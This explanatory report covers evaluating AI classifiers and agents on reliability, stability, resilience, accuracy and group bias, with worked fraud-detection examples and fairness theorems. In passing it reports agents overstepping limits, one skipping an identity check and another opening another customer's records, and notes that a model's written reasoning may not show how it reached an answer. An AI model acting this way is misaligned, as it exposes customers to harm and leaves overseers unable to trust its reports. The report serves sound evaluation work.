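# Evaluating AI systems for reliability, stability and resilience alongside accuracy and bias

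## What reliability, stability and resilience mean, and what accuracy leaves out

Evaluating an AI system means running it on cases where someone knows the right result, or can judge the result afterwards, and measuring its performance in numbers that help people decide whether to use it. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of test cases the system gets right. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) notes that most machine-learning projects focus on accuracy, and that it leaves out a lot, including how a system handles changed inputs and whether its stated confidence can be trusted. Because accuracy is an average over cases, two systems with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

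Suppose an airline has two customer-service systems that each handle 90% of requests correctly. The first fails every time on bookings that involve a second airline, but makes no other mistakes. The second fails on one request in ten of any kind, and may get a request right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon. An accuracy test cannot distinguish them, but the airline would treat them very differently. It can send every two-airline booking to a member of staff and leave the rest to the first system. No such rule exists for the second system, so someone has to check every answer. If two customers send the second system the same request, and its failures are independent of each other, the chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, compared with zero for the first system.

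Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*: developers can debug or isolate a fixed set of failures, but not a set that changes with every run. According to the paper, how much this matters depends on whether a person oversees the system. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

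The first system is not better for everyone, however. If the requests it always gets wrong come from customers who write in Portuguese, those customers never get a right answer, whereas the second system would answer them correctly nine times in ten. Random failures can also be partly remedied in a way that fixed ones cannot. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the airline can ask the second system three times and take the majority answer, which is right in 97.2% of cases if the failures are independent. This does not help if the system has already paid out a refund. The airline therefore needs to know which of the two systems it has, and it cannot learn that from the accuracy score.

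### The basic terms

Classifiers and agents will serve as examples. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. For example, an airline's agent might look up bookings and issue refunds.

Accuracy is the share of cases a system handles correctly. A filter that sorts 970 of 1,000 test messages correctly has an accuracy of 97%, and an agent that completes 45 of 50 booking changes as the airline's policy requires has an accuracy of 90%.

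Group bias is a difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. A spam filter has this bias if it sends legitimate messages from non-native speakers to the junk folder more often than those from native speakers. An agent has it if it rejects valid refund claims more often when the customer writes in Spanish. In statistics, "bias" means a systematic error that pushes an estimate in one direction, and a system can have either kind of bias without the other.

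Reliability means performing as required consistently, across repeated runs and over time, under stated conditions. A spam filter whose internals stay fixed will normally give the same message the same label, so the main question is usually whether it catches as large a share of spam in December as it did in June. Agents can also vary between repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues imagine one that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. Variation makes a system unreliable only if it keeps the system from performing as required. A brainstorming tool is meant to return different ideas on each run, and an agent may reach the same correct refund by different steps without being unreliable, unless someone needs to audit those steps.

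Stability means maintaining performance under ordinary disturbances such as noise, rewording, tool faults and unusual cases. A stable filter still recognises a legitimate message that contains typos. A stable agent books the same flight whether the customer asks for "Friday morning" or "Friday AM". If its search tool times out, it tries again, whereas a brittle agent might report that no flights exist.

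Resilience means maintaining performance when someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. The filter faces spammers who respell words to slip past it. In a case that Rabanser and colleagues describe under another heading, the agent skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder and no harm results, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get past the check the same way. Resilience differs from stability in that an adversary chooses the disturbance. The same misspelt word tests stability when a hurried customer types it by mistake, and resilience when a spammer picks it after trying forty spellings to find one that works.

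Robustness is the umbrella term for reliability, stability and resilience. Claims about any of them hold only within some operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, tools and environment that the claim covers. To check such a claim, an evaluator needs a metric, a defined calculation that turns test results into a number. Often the objective can't be measured directly, so the evaluator uses a proxy, a metric that stands in for it. Complaints per thousand customers, for example, might stand in for satisfaction. A stress test deliberately puts the system under harder conditions than normal use. An acceptance threshold is the value, fixed before testing, that a result must reach for the system to pass.

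### Data, shift and confidence

Developers build a machine-learning system by adjusting it until it does well on a set of examples, the training data. They then measure it on test data, a separate set of examples not used in training. Using separate data helps them catch overfitting, where a system has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It does not show how well the system will do in conditions that differ from those in both sets.

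That difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers built or tested it on is called distribution shift. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier that detects tumours in medical images. Images from the same type of sensor as the training images pose no shift. Images from another hospital or another manufacturer's sensor differ a little, and ideally the classifier would keep working on them. It may not be able to perform well on a type of tumour that never appeared in training, so the most useful response there is to flag the image as unfamiliar. Shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift, and it would occur if a hospital replaced its scanners one by one.

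Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the images to which the classifier gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one. Poor calibration causes practical problems because people base rules on confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that blocks any software change when its reviewing agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. The team then finds that the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and that the rule has blocked dozens of sound changes. Even good calibration isn't enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to check.

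### Three vocabularies

The division into reliability, stability and resilience comes from *Ensuring Reliable AI in Real World Situations*, which the consultancy Deloitte's German firm published in June 2022. The paper treats the three as criteria of robustness, alongside more familiar aspects of performance such as accuracy and bias. Reliability means accuracy that meets expectations consistently over time; stability means good performance both in general and under stress, without undue sensitivity to natural noise; and resilience means that nobody can easily manipulate the model through weaknesses in its code or training data. The paper also promotes a software tool, AI Qualify, that scores models on these criteria. Deloitte offers no evidence that robustness has exactly these parts, and the categories overlap. The definitions place edge cases under stability, but the third step of the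 testing procedure is called "Resilience to edge-case vulnerabilities". The scheme is still useful in practice because it separates three kinds of testing, with repeated tests for reliability, disturbed inputs for stability and attacks on the system for resilience.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms differently. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, most of the definitions come from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness, which the chapter also calls generalizability, is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated uses. NIST therefore treats robustness as one property alongside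 reliability, whereas Deloitte uses the word for the whole group of properties. NIST also defines resilience more broadly than Deloitte does, as the ability to withstand any unexpected adverse event, hostile or not, and to degrade safely when necessary. An agent's ability to cope with a crashed database would thus count as resilience under NIST's definition but as stability under Deloitte's. NIST's definition of bias is also broader than group bias, since it includes institutional practices and the ways people misread a system's output.

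Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, reverse the hierarchy by making reliability the umbrella term. They divide it into four dimensions, drawn from safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture, and measure these on 15 models. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions. Robustness is graceful degradation when conditions depart from the normal. Predictability is how well a system's confidence tracks its success. Safety, which they deliberately define narrowly, concerns how much harm the system's failures do. They do not cover deliberate attacks.

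Rabanser and colleagues also concede that engineers already have a stricter definition of reliability, the probability that a system will work without failure for a set time under set conditions. This definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known pattern of demand and settled operating conditions, and they think agents currently lack all three. That seems right for a general assistant that may encounter any web page or instruction, but it is less convincing for an airline's refund agent, whose owner can define failure and estimate what customers will ask.

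| Property | Word kept here | Deloitte | NIST | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance across runs and over time | reliability | reliability (over time) | reliability | consistency (across runs) |
| Performance under ordinary disturbances | stability | stability | robustness; resilience for adverse events | robustness |
| Performance under deliberate attack | resilience | resilience | resilience, as part of security | out of scope |
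| Confidence that matches the rate of success | calibration | examined under reliability | no term | predictability |
| Harm done by failures | severity of failure | no term | safety | safety |
| The family as a whole | robustness | robustness | no single term | reliability |

From here on, this report uses the terms as defined in the second column, whatever a cited source calls the property. Readers who move between sources will need to translate, especially with "robustness" and "reliability", because each term refers to the overall property in one scheme and to one part of it in another. There is no sign yet of agreement on definitions. A technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2021), lists robustness, resiliency, reliability and accuracy side by side. NIST, the US standards institute, was still asking the public how to define the terms of AI measurement when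 it published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August.

### Why each property needs its own test

A system can fail on any one of these properties while the others hold. The spam filter with fixed internals is repeatable, but a single typing error may still change its classification. Turri and colleagues note this as a general hazard of AI systems, which can behave as expected on one input but not on a similar one. The reverse case is easier to miss. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when customers use the standard wording and 80% when they rephrase. It looks stable because rewording doesn't lower its average success rate, but it may succeed on different tasks each time it runs.

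A system can be stable without being resilient, because random noise in an image rarely forms the particular pattern that misleads a classifier, whereas an attacker searches for that pattern and needs to find it only once. A classifier that withstands every possible change up to a certain size also withstands random changes up to that size, but this guarantee does not cover a renamed database field or a tool that times out. An agent that ignores every malicious instruction in its documents may still stall when either occurs. No kind of robustness rules out group bias, since a system can be wrong about the same people on every run, however they phrase the request.

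Deloitte points out that models can often reach the same performance on the evaluation data in several ways, and that models that perform equally well on those data can behave differently elsewhere. This problem, known as under-specification, is one reason accuracy cannot stand in for reliability, stability and resilience. A Stanford study of more than 500 image classifiers also supports this. According to CSET's summary, most changes to training improved one measure of reliability and left the others much as they were.

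Accuracy alone is not a sufficient goal for developers. A system that got everything right would by definition be consistent, and it would have no errors to distribute unequally between groups. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that it doesn't matter yet, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep devising harder ones. Even a perfect score applies only to a particular test set under the conditions of the test. A spam filter that sorted all of last year's mail correctly can still let through a message that a spammer writes tomorrow.

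## Writing the evaluation plan before any test is run

An evaluation plan is a document in which evaluators commit, before testing, to what they will test and what result will count as good enough. Accuracy, group bias, reliability, stability and resilience each need their own test, so evaluators without a plan soon have dozens of numbers and can choose which to believe.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a bank is choosing between two classifiers, model A and model B, to screen card payments for fraud. Each classifier either flags a payment as suspected fraud or lets it through. The bank will test both on 100,000 past payments, 1,000 of which were fraudulent.

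### The decision and the exact system

The plan starts with the decision that the results will inform. Here the bank must decide whether to let A, B or neither block payments before a person reviews them. "Neither" has to be an option because the better of the two models may still be unfit for the job. If the bank only wanted to sort payments into a queue for its staff, a false alarm would take a few minutes of staff time instead of leaving a customer unable to pay at a till, so the bank could tolerate more false alarms.

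*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the purpose of an evaluation first because it shapes every later choice. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should then define exactly what they want to measure and state what they are leaving out. In the network's example of a hiring tool, an employer that fears missing strong candidates needs a different metric from one that mainly wants to filter out weak ones.

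The bank can't base its decision on a supplier's test report alone. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. The supplier can verify a fraud model before delivery, but validating it requires knowledge of the bank's customers and losses.

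Next, the plan specifies the system under test, which includes more than the model. For the bank, it includes the model version, the software that calculates inputs such as a customer's spending in the past hour, and the score above which the bank flags a payment. For an agent, it includes the prompt, tools, permissions and harness, meaning the software that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and manages what it keeps in memory.

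A result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. Its scores measure how efficiently a system completes the environments compared with humans, not the share it solves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no provider, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

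Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models. A company that planned to run Astra with OpenAI's own features might learn more from the 99.9%. The International Network similarly says that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but that whether they also standardise prompts and settings should depend on whether they want to compare models or find the best a model can do. If a plan named only "GPT-6 Astra", someone could later choose whichever score suited them, and the two differ by 37 points.

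The system under test should cover everything between the request and the action that follows, including any people who approve it, because testing each part separately isn't enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model then presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The outcome is wrong although no single part appears to have failed.

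### Failure, severity and operating conditions

A definition of failure has to cover both the result and how the system reaches it. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as failures. By that standard, an airline's AI agent that opens another customer's records fails even if it then issues the right refund. They also count a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be a justification composed after the fact, and so may not show how the model reached its answer. Logged actions, such as opening a customer's records, are a firmer basis for a plan.

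Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks grounds for an answer and hands the case to a person. That seems right, but it needs a limit, because a system that handed over every case would never fail. The plan should state how many cases staff can take.

The bank's plan sorts failures into classes by severity, covering both fraudulent payments let through and honest ones flagged. A false alarm is minor if the customer can clear it by tapping a phone notification, but serious if it leaves them unable to pay for a hotel room late at night. The bank grades missed fraud by the money lost and treats any fault that lets all payments through unscreened as critical. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points to an even wider range of failures among agents, from an answer in the wrong format to a deleted production database,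 all of which an accuracy score counts as equal errors.

Pan and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

Suppose one system fails on 2% of payments at an average cost of £5, and another fails on 0.1% at an average cost of £500. The expected cost per payment is 10p for the first and 50p for the second, so the second is five times as risky even though it fails a twentieth as often. This formula is less helpful when most failures are harmless and a very few are catastrophic, which Pan and colleagues say is common with agents. A test may contain none of the catastrophic cases, which would make the average cost misleadingly low. A separate rule for critical failures is safer, such as an investigation after any single occurrence. The evaluators should also define the severity classes before testing,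 so that they aren't influenced by a wish to classify an embarrassing failure as minor.

The bank can use failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, to find out what could go wrong. The team lists the ways each part could fail, along with each failure's likely cause, the sign that would reveal it and the control that would limit the damage. The version that Pan and colleagues adapt for AI covers technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of systems and people. The bank would list a late data feed as a component failure, with a jump in missing values as its sign and a switch to simpler rules as its control.

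The bank next specifies the operating conditions. Its plan covers payments by personal customers at ordinary and holiday volumes, with data feeds that sometimes arrive late and fraudsters who change their methods. It excludes business accounts, so a good result won't show how well the system handles them. A team could make almost any system pass by defining these conditions narrowly enough. The bank can guard against this by comparing the conditions with its recent payment records to see how much real traffic they leave out.

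### A test for each claim

After settling the system and its conditions, the bank lists the claims it wants to make about a model and gives each a metric, data, a stress test where one applies, and a threshold.

| Claim | Metric | Data | Stress test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tells fraud from honest payments in normal use | Share of fraud caught; share of honest payments flagged | 100,000 past card payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent | None; these results are the baseline | No pass mark; the bank uses the results to compare A and B |
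| It works equally well from month to month | The same two shares for each month | The same payments in date order | Busy periods such as December | No pass mark; a marked fall leads to a retest |
| It still catches fraud under stress | Share of fraud caught | The same payments, altered | Missing or late data, unusual spending, and changes a fraudster might make to avoid detection | At least 60% of fraud caught |
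| Its false alarms do not fall much more heavily on one customer group | The lower group false-alarm rate divided by the higher | The 99,000 honest payments, split by group | Repeated on the altered payments, for information | At least 0.8 |

The 60% threshold means that a model must still catch at least 600 of the 1,000 frauds under stress. The last row compares the two groups' false-alarm rates as a ratio, so if the higher rate is 2.5%, the lower must be at least 2%. Rates of 25% and 20% would also pass, so the bank has to check the first row to see whether there are too many false alarms overall. These thresholds don't establish whether 1,000 frauds are a large enough sample to support the conclusions.

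To calculate the ratio, the bank must know which group each customer belongs to, and it may not have that information. EU law already gave providers of high-risk AI systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends that basis to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary.

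The plan should also name who checks the answer key. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, penalised agents for confident answers that were right. Removing the affected tasks improved measures of how well confidence tracked success for nearly every agent. The bank's labels have similar weaknesses, since some victims never report a fraud and some customers dispute payments they have forgotten making. When software does the grading, the International Network advises checking its grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

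### Why thresholds come before results

Passing a threshold is evidence about a system only if the system could have failed. Suppose a bank sees that its model catches 57% of fraud under stress, then decides that 55% is enough to pass. Had the model caught 52%, the bank might have settled on 50%, and the model would still have passed. If good and bad models both pass, the result doesn't help the bank tell which it has.

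This can happen without any dishonesty, because evaluators also choose which metrics to emphasise. If an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing each of ten metrics by luck, and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least one. A bank that decides afterwards which metric matters most could then choose one that the model passed. If the metrics are related, the chance is lower, but usually still well above 5%.

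The plan should also name the method of analysis, because an analyst who chose it after seeing the results of two methods could report either one. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, to see whether the cars were leaving autonomous mode less often per mile. For Waymo, the estimated rate fell by about 2% a month. Under a standard statistical method, the estimated monthly change in the logarithm of the rate was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. But the counts varied about twice as much as that method assumes. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

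A threshold fixed early can still be badly chosen. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on the consequences of the system's failure. The bank can do the same by starting from the fraud losses it could bear in a bad week and calculating the share of fraud that a model must catch. It should do this before reading the suppliers' stress-test results, since a threshold chosen with those figures in mind is already partly fitted to the models.

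Testing sometimes shows that the plan was wrong. The bank might find that some of its altered payments could never occur, because the card network would reject them. It should then correct the test, record what it changed and why, and run the corrected version on payments it has not yet used. The International Network asks for a similar record, including how each change affected the results, when evaluators refine prompts or scoring rules during an evaluation.

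### When to test again

Test results hold for the system and conditions that produced them. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. The conditions around a system can also change, even if nobody modifies it. Another NIST report (2026), on monitoring AI after deployment, gives drift as one reason to keep measuring, but describes good practice in the area as still at an early stage.

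The bank's plan lists the events that will trigger a retest: a new model version or flagging score, a new data feed, use on another type of customer, a marked fall in the share of fraud caught, or a fraud method that repeatedly gets past the model. Running every test after every small change would be expensive, so the bank could run a short set of tests after each change and the full evaluation after a major one. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require notice of updates. Otherwise, the bank may not know that the system has changed since it was tested.

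### What official guidance asks for

The draft closest to this procedure is AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework that NIST published in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages, in which evaluators "articulate and organize" their objectives, "define and construct" the assessment, "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate" the results. The bank's decision belongs to the first stage, and its table of claims to the second.

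NIST does not supply a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers this a strength because, in his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. But an organisation with weak objectives can go through all four stages and still learn little. Marks suggests asking what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they left untested. The comment period on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

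AI 800-2 is narrower. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026, which covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures their objective directly or is only a proxy, report the uncertainty in scores, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. They should also consider carefully before giving a model internet access, since it may look up the answers.

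The draft focuses on capability, although NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The Princeton researchers want reliability to be an evaluation objective in its own right. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers would require repeated runs. Their case is strong for agents, whose results can change between runs, but weaker for a classifier like the bank's if it always gives the same payment the same score.

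Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network was still citing the initial draft in July. The NIST centre behind the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes. In November, the centre opened another draft for comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft covers uplift, the extent to which AI helps people carry out tasks.

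Unlike NIST's guidance, which is voluntary, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article addresses errors and faults as well as deliberate attacks, so it covers reliability, stability and resilience under other names. It gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, so providers still have to set and defend their own thresholds.

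These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards that providers need for compliance were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

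One of the awaited standards is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. According to the record kept by Serbia's standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), it sets out high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Comments closed on 6 January 2026, and the text was still a draft in June. Once the EU cites a standard like this in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

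The bank's own system would probably fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

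## Choosing measures of accuracy and bias

Once the bank has run models A and B on its 100,000 past payments, it can sort each model's results into four categories: fraud the model caught, fraud it missed, honest payments it flagged by mistake, and honest payments it let through. Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix, and most measures of accuracy and group bias are ratios between its cells. Model A catches 600 of the 1,000 frauds and raises 300 false alarms. Model B catches 850 frauds but raises 1,650 false alarms.

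### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest payments that the model flags. In research papers, recall is often called the true positive rate (TPR), precision the positive predictive value (PPV), and the false-alarm rate the false positive rate (FPR).

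| | Model A | Model B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 1,000 | 600 | 850 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 99,000 honest payments | 300 | 1,650 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 60% | 85% | 0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 34.0% | undefined |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Cost of errors | €81,500 | €38,250 | €200,000 |

Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on how many honest payments a model flags, but a model can look poor on one and good on the other. Two-thirds of B's flags are wrong, yet B flags only one honest payment in 60. The first figure matters more to the staff who review flagged payments, and the second matters more to honest customers.

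Accuracy is a poor guide here because 99% of the payments are honest. A model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, so it would beat B on accuracy while catching no fraud. A supplier paid according to accuracy would have a reason to make B catch less fraud.

The cost row assumes that a missed fraud costs the bank €200 and a false alarm €5. Model A misses 400 frauds and raises 300 false alarms, which costs 400 × €200 + 300 × €5, or €81,500. Model B's errors cost €38,250. B therefore has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest cost. The rankings differ because accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed fraud.

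The bank's cost estimates could be quite wrong without changing the result. B catches 250 more frauds than A and raises 1,350 more false alarms, so it is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than 5.4 times as much as a false alarm. The bank puts that ratio at 40. In other fields the ratio is less clear. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending in which a missed case costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. If two such tools differed in their errors as A and B do, the lowest estimate would favor A and the highest would favor B.

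The €5 also covers only the bank's own costs. A customer who can't pay for a hotel room late at night may lose far more. If including customers' losses raised the average cost of a false alarm to €37, the two models would cost about the same.

The ranking also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are positive (here, fraudulent). Suppose only 0.1% of payments were fraudulent instead of 1%, and both models kept the same recall and false-alarm rate. B's precision would fall from 34% to about 5%, because there would be far less fraud to find among about as many honest payments. A would now be cheaper, at about €9,500 per 100,000 payments against €11,300 for B.

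Staff time may also limit the choice of measure. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that when people can act on only a fixed number of cases, they generally care more about precision than accuracy. If its staff could review only 900 payments, the bank should compare the models on the 900 payments that each one scores as most suspicious.

### Differences between groups

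Of the 99,000 honest payments, 90,000 come from customers in group X and 9,000 from customers in group Y.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in group X, of 90,000 | 270 (0.30%) | 1,350 (1.5%) |
| False alarms in group Y, of 9,000 | 30 (0.33%) | 300 (3.3%) |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The bank's plan requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so A passes and B fails. Group Y makes 9% of the honest payments but receives 18% of B's false alarms. The cost total doesn't reflect this because it adds up false alarms regardless of who receives them.

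The figure of 0.8 comes from US employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that, under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers have since adopted 0.8 as a general convention. The bank applies it to false-alarm rates, which the rule was not written for, so it should be ready to defend the figure on other grounds.

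*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) expresses gaps as ratios but notes that absolute differences are more common. B's gap sounds more serious as a ratio of 0.45 than as a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Ratios can exaggerate a gap when errors are very rare. Rates of 0.01% and 0.03% would fail the bank's test, although group Y would receive only about three false alarms in 9,000 payments. Reporting the rates themselves along with whichever comparison the plan uses is safer.

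Evaluators can also compare groups on measures other than false alarms. A model has equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, if it flags the same share of each group's payments, counting fraudulent and legitimate payments together. It has equal error rates if both its false-alarm rate and its recall are the same in each group. It has equal precision, or predictive parity, if its flags are equally likely to be right in every group. For a system that gives scores instead of flags, the counterpart is calibration within each group, so that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of fraud for everyone.

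### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was equally precise for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates.

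Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and confirmed both claims, that the tool was equally precise for Black and white defendants and that its error rates for the two groups differed. She also proved that a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

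The proof needs only the definitions above. Take a group in which a share *p* of people are positive cases. The classifier catches a share TPR of them, so correct flags make up *p* × TPR of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. With a precision of 0.8, for example, that is one false alarm for every four correct flags. Multiplying the two gives false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of people who are not positive cases, gives the false-alarm rate:

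FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a classifier has the same precision (PPV) and recall (TPR) in two groups but the base rate *p* differs, its false positive rate (FPR) must also differ. Suppose precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.2 and 0.4. In the first group, the classifier correctly flags 140 of the 200 positive cases and wrongly flags 35 of the other 800 people, an FPR of 4.4%. In the second, it correctly flags 280 of the 400 positive cases and wrongly flags 70 of the other 600 people, an FPR of 11.7%.

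A developer could lower the second group's false-alarm rate to 4.4%, but then precision or recall would have to differ between the groups. If recall stayed at 0.7, precision in the second group would have to rise to about 0.91. If precision stayed at 0.8, recall would have to fall to about 0.26, and the classifier would miss nearly three-quarters of the positive cases in that group. A useful classifier can match all three measures across the groups only if the base rates are equal or it never raises a false alarm.

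Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability. The result concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for positive cases, and the same average score in both groups for negative cases. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

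Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) report in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration across all its thresholds. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some further criterion. That criterion may not matter to anyone; for example, it might reflect the time of day at which each group tends to shop. The theorem is a good reason not to call a model "fair" just because it has passed a checklist, but the items on it may still be worth testing.

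### How much the conflict matters in practice

These results rule out exact equality, which few evaluators need. Bell and colleagues argue that small tolerances remove much of the conflict. They counted the combinations of precision and error rates, in whole percentages, that kept the two groups within a given tolerance of each other on all three measures. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

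They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For a Ukrainian maths exam, the outcome they predicted had a base rate of 40% among rural students and 28% among urban ones. Even so, they could select anywhere from 5% to 90% of the students and meet all three constraints without losing precision. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found no number of students they could select this way.

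This evidence is limited because the search used the known outcomes to pick the students. It shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a developer could train a model to find it in advance. However, *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites separate tests on 18 real datasets, which also suggested that the theory overstates the practical trade-offs.

A tolerance set in percentage points also works badly for rare outcomes. B's false-alarm rates differ by only 1.8 points, so B would pass a test that allows a 5-point gap, even though an honest payment from group Y is more than twice as likely to trigger an alarm.

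The theorems assume that base rates are fixed, but base rates may change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows mathematically that equal precision and equal error rates can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. Fraudsters do adapt, but the bank could not confirm this effect from past payments because they record how people behaved under its old system.

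### Choosing among the measures

A model usually can't satisfy every measure, so evaluators have to consider how a wrong decision would affect the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. For a decision to detain someone, it suggests equal false-alarm rates, because each false alarm means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to a clinical score needs that score to be calibrated, so that it means the same for every patient.

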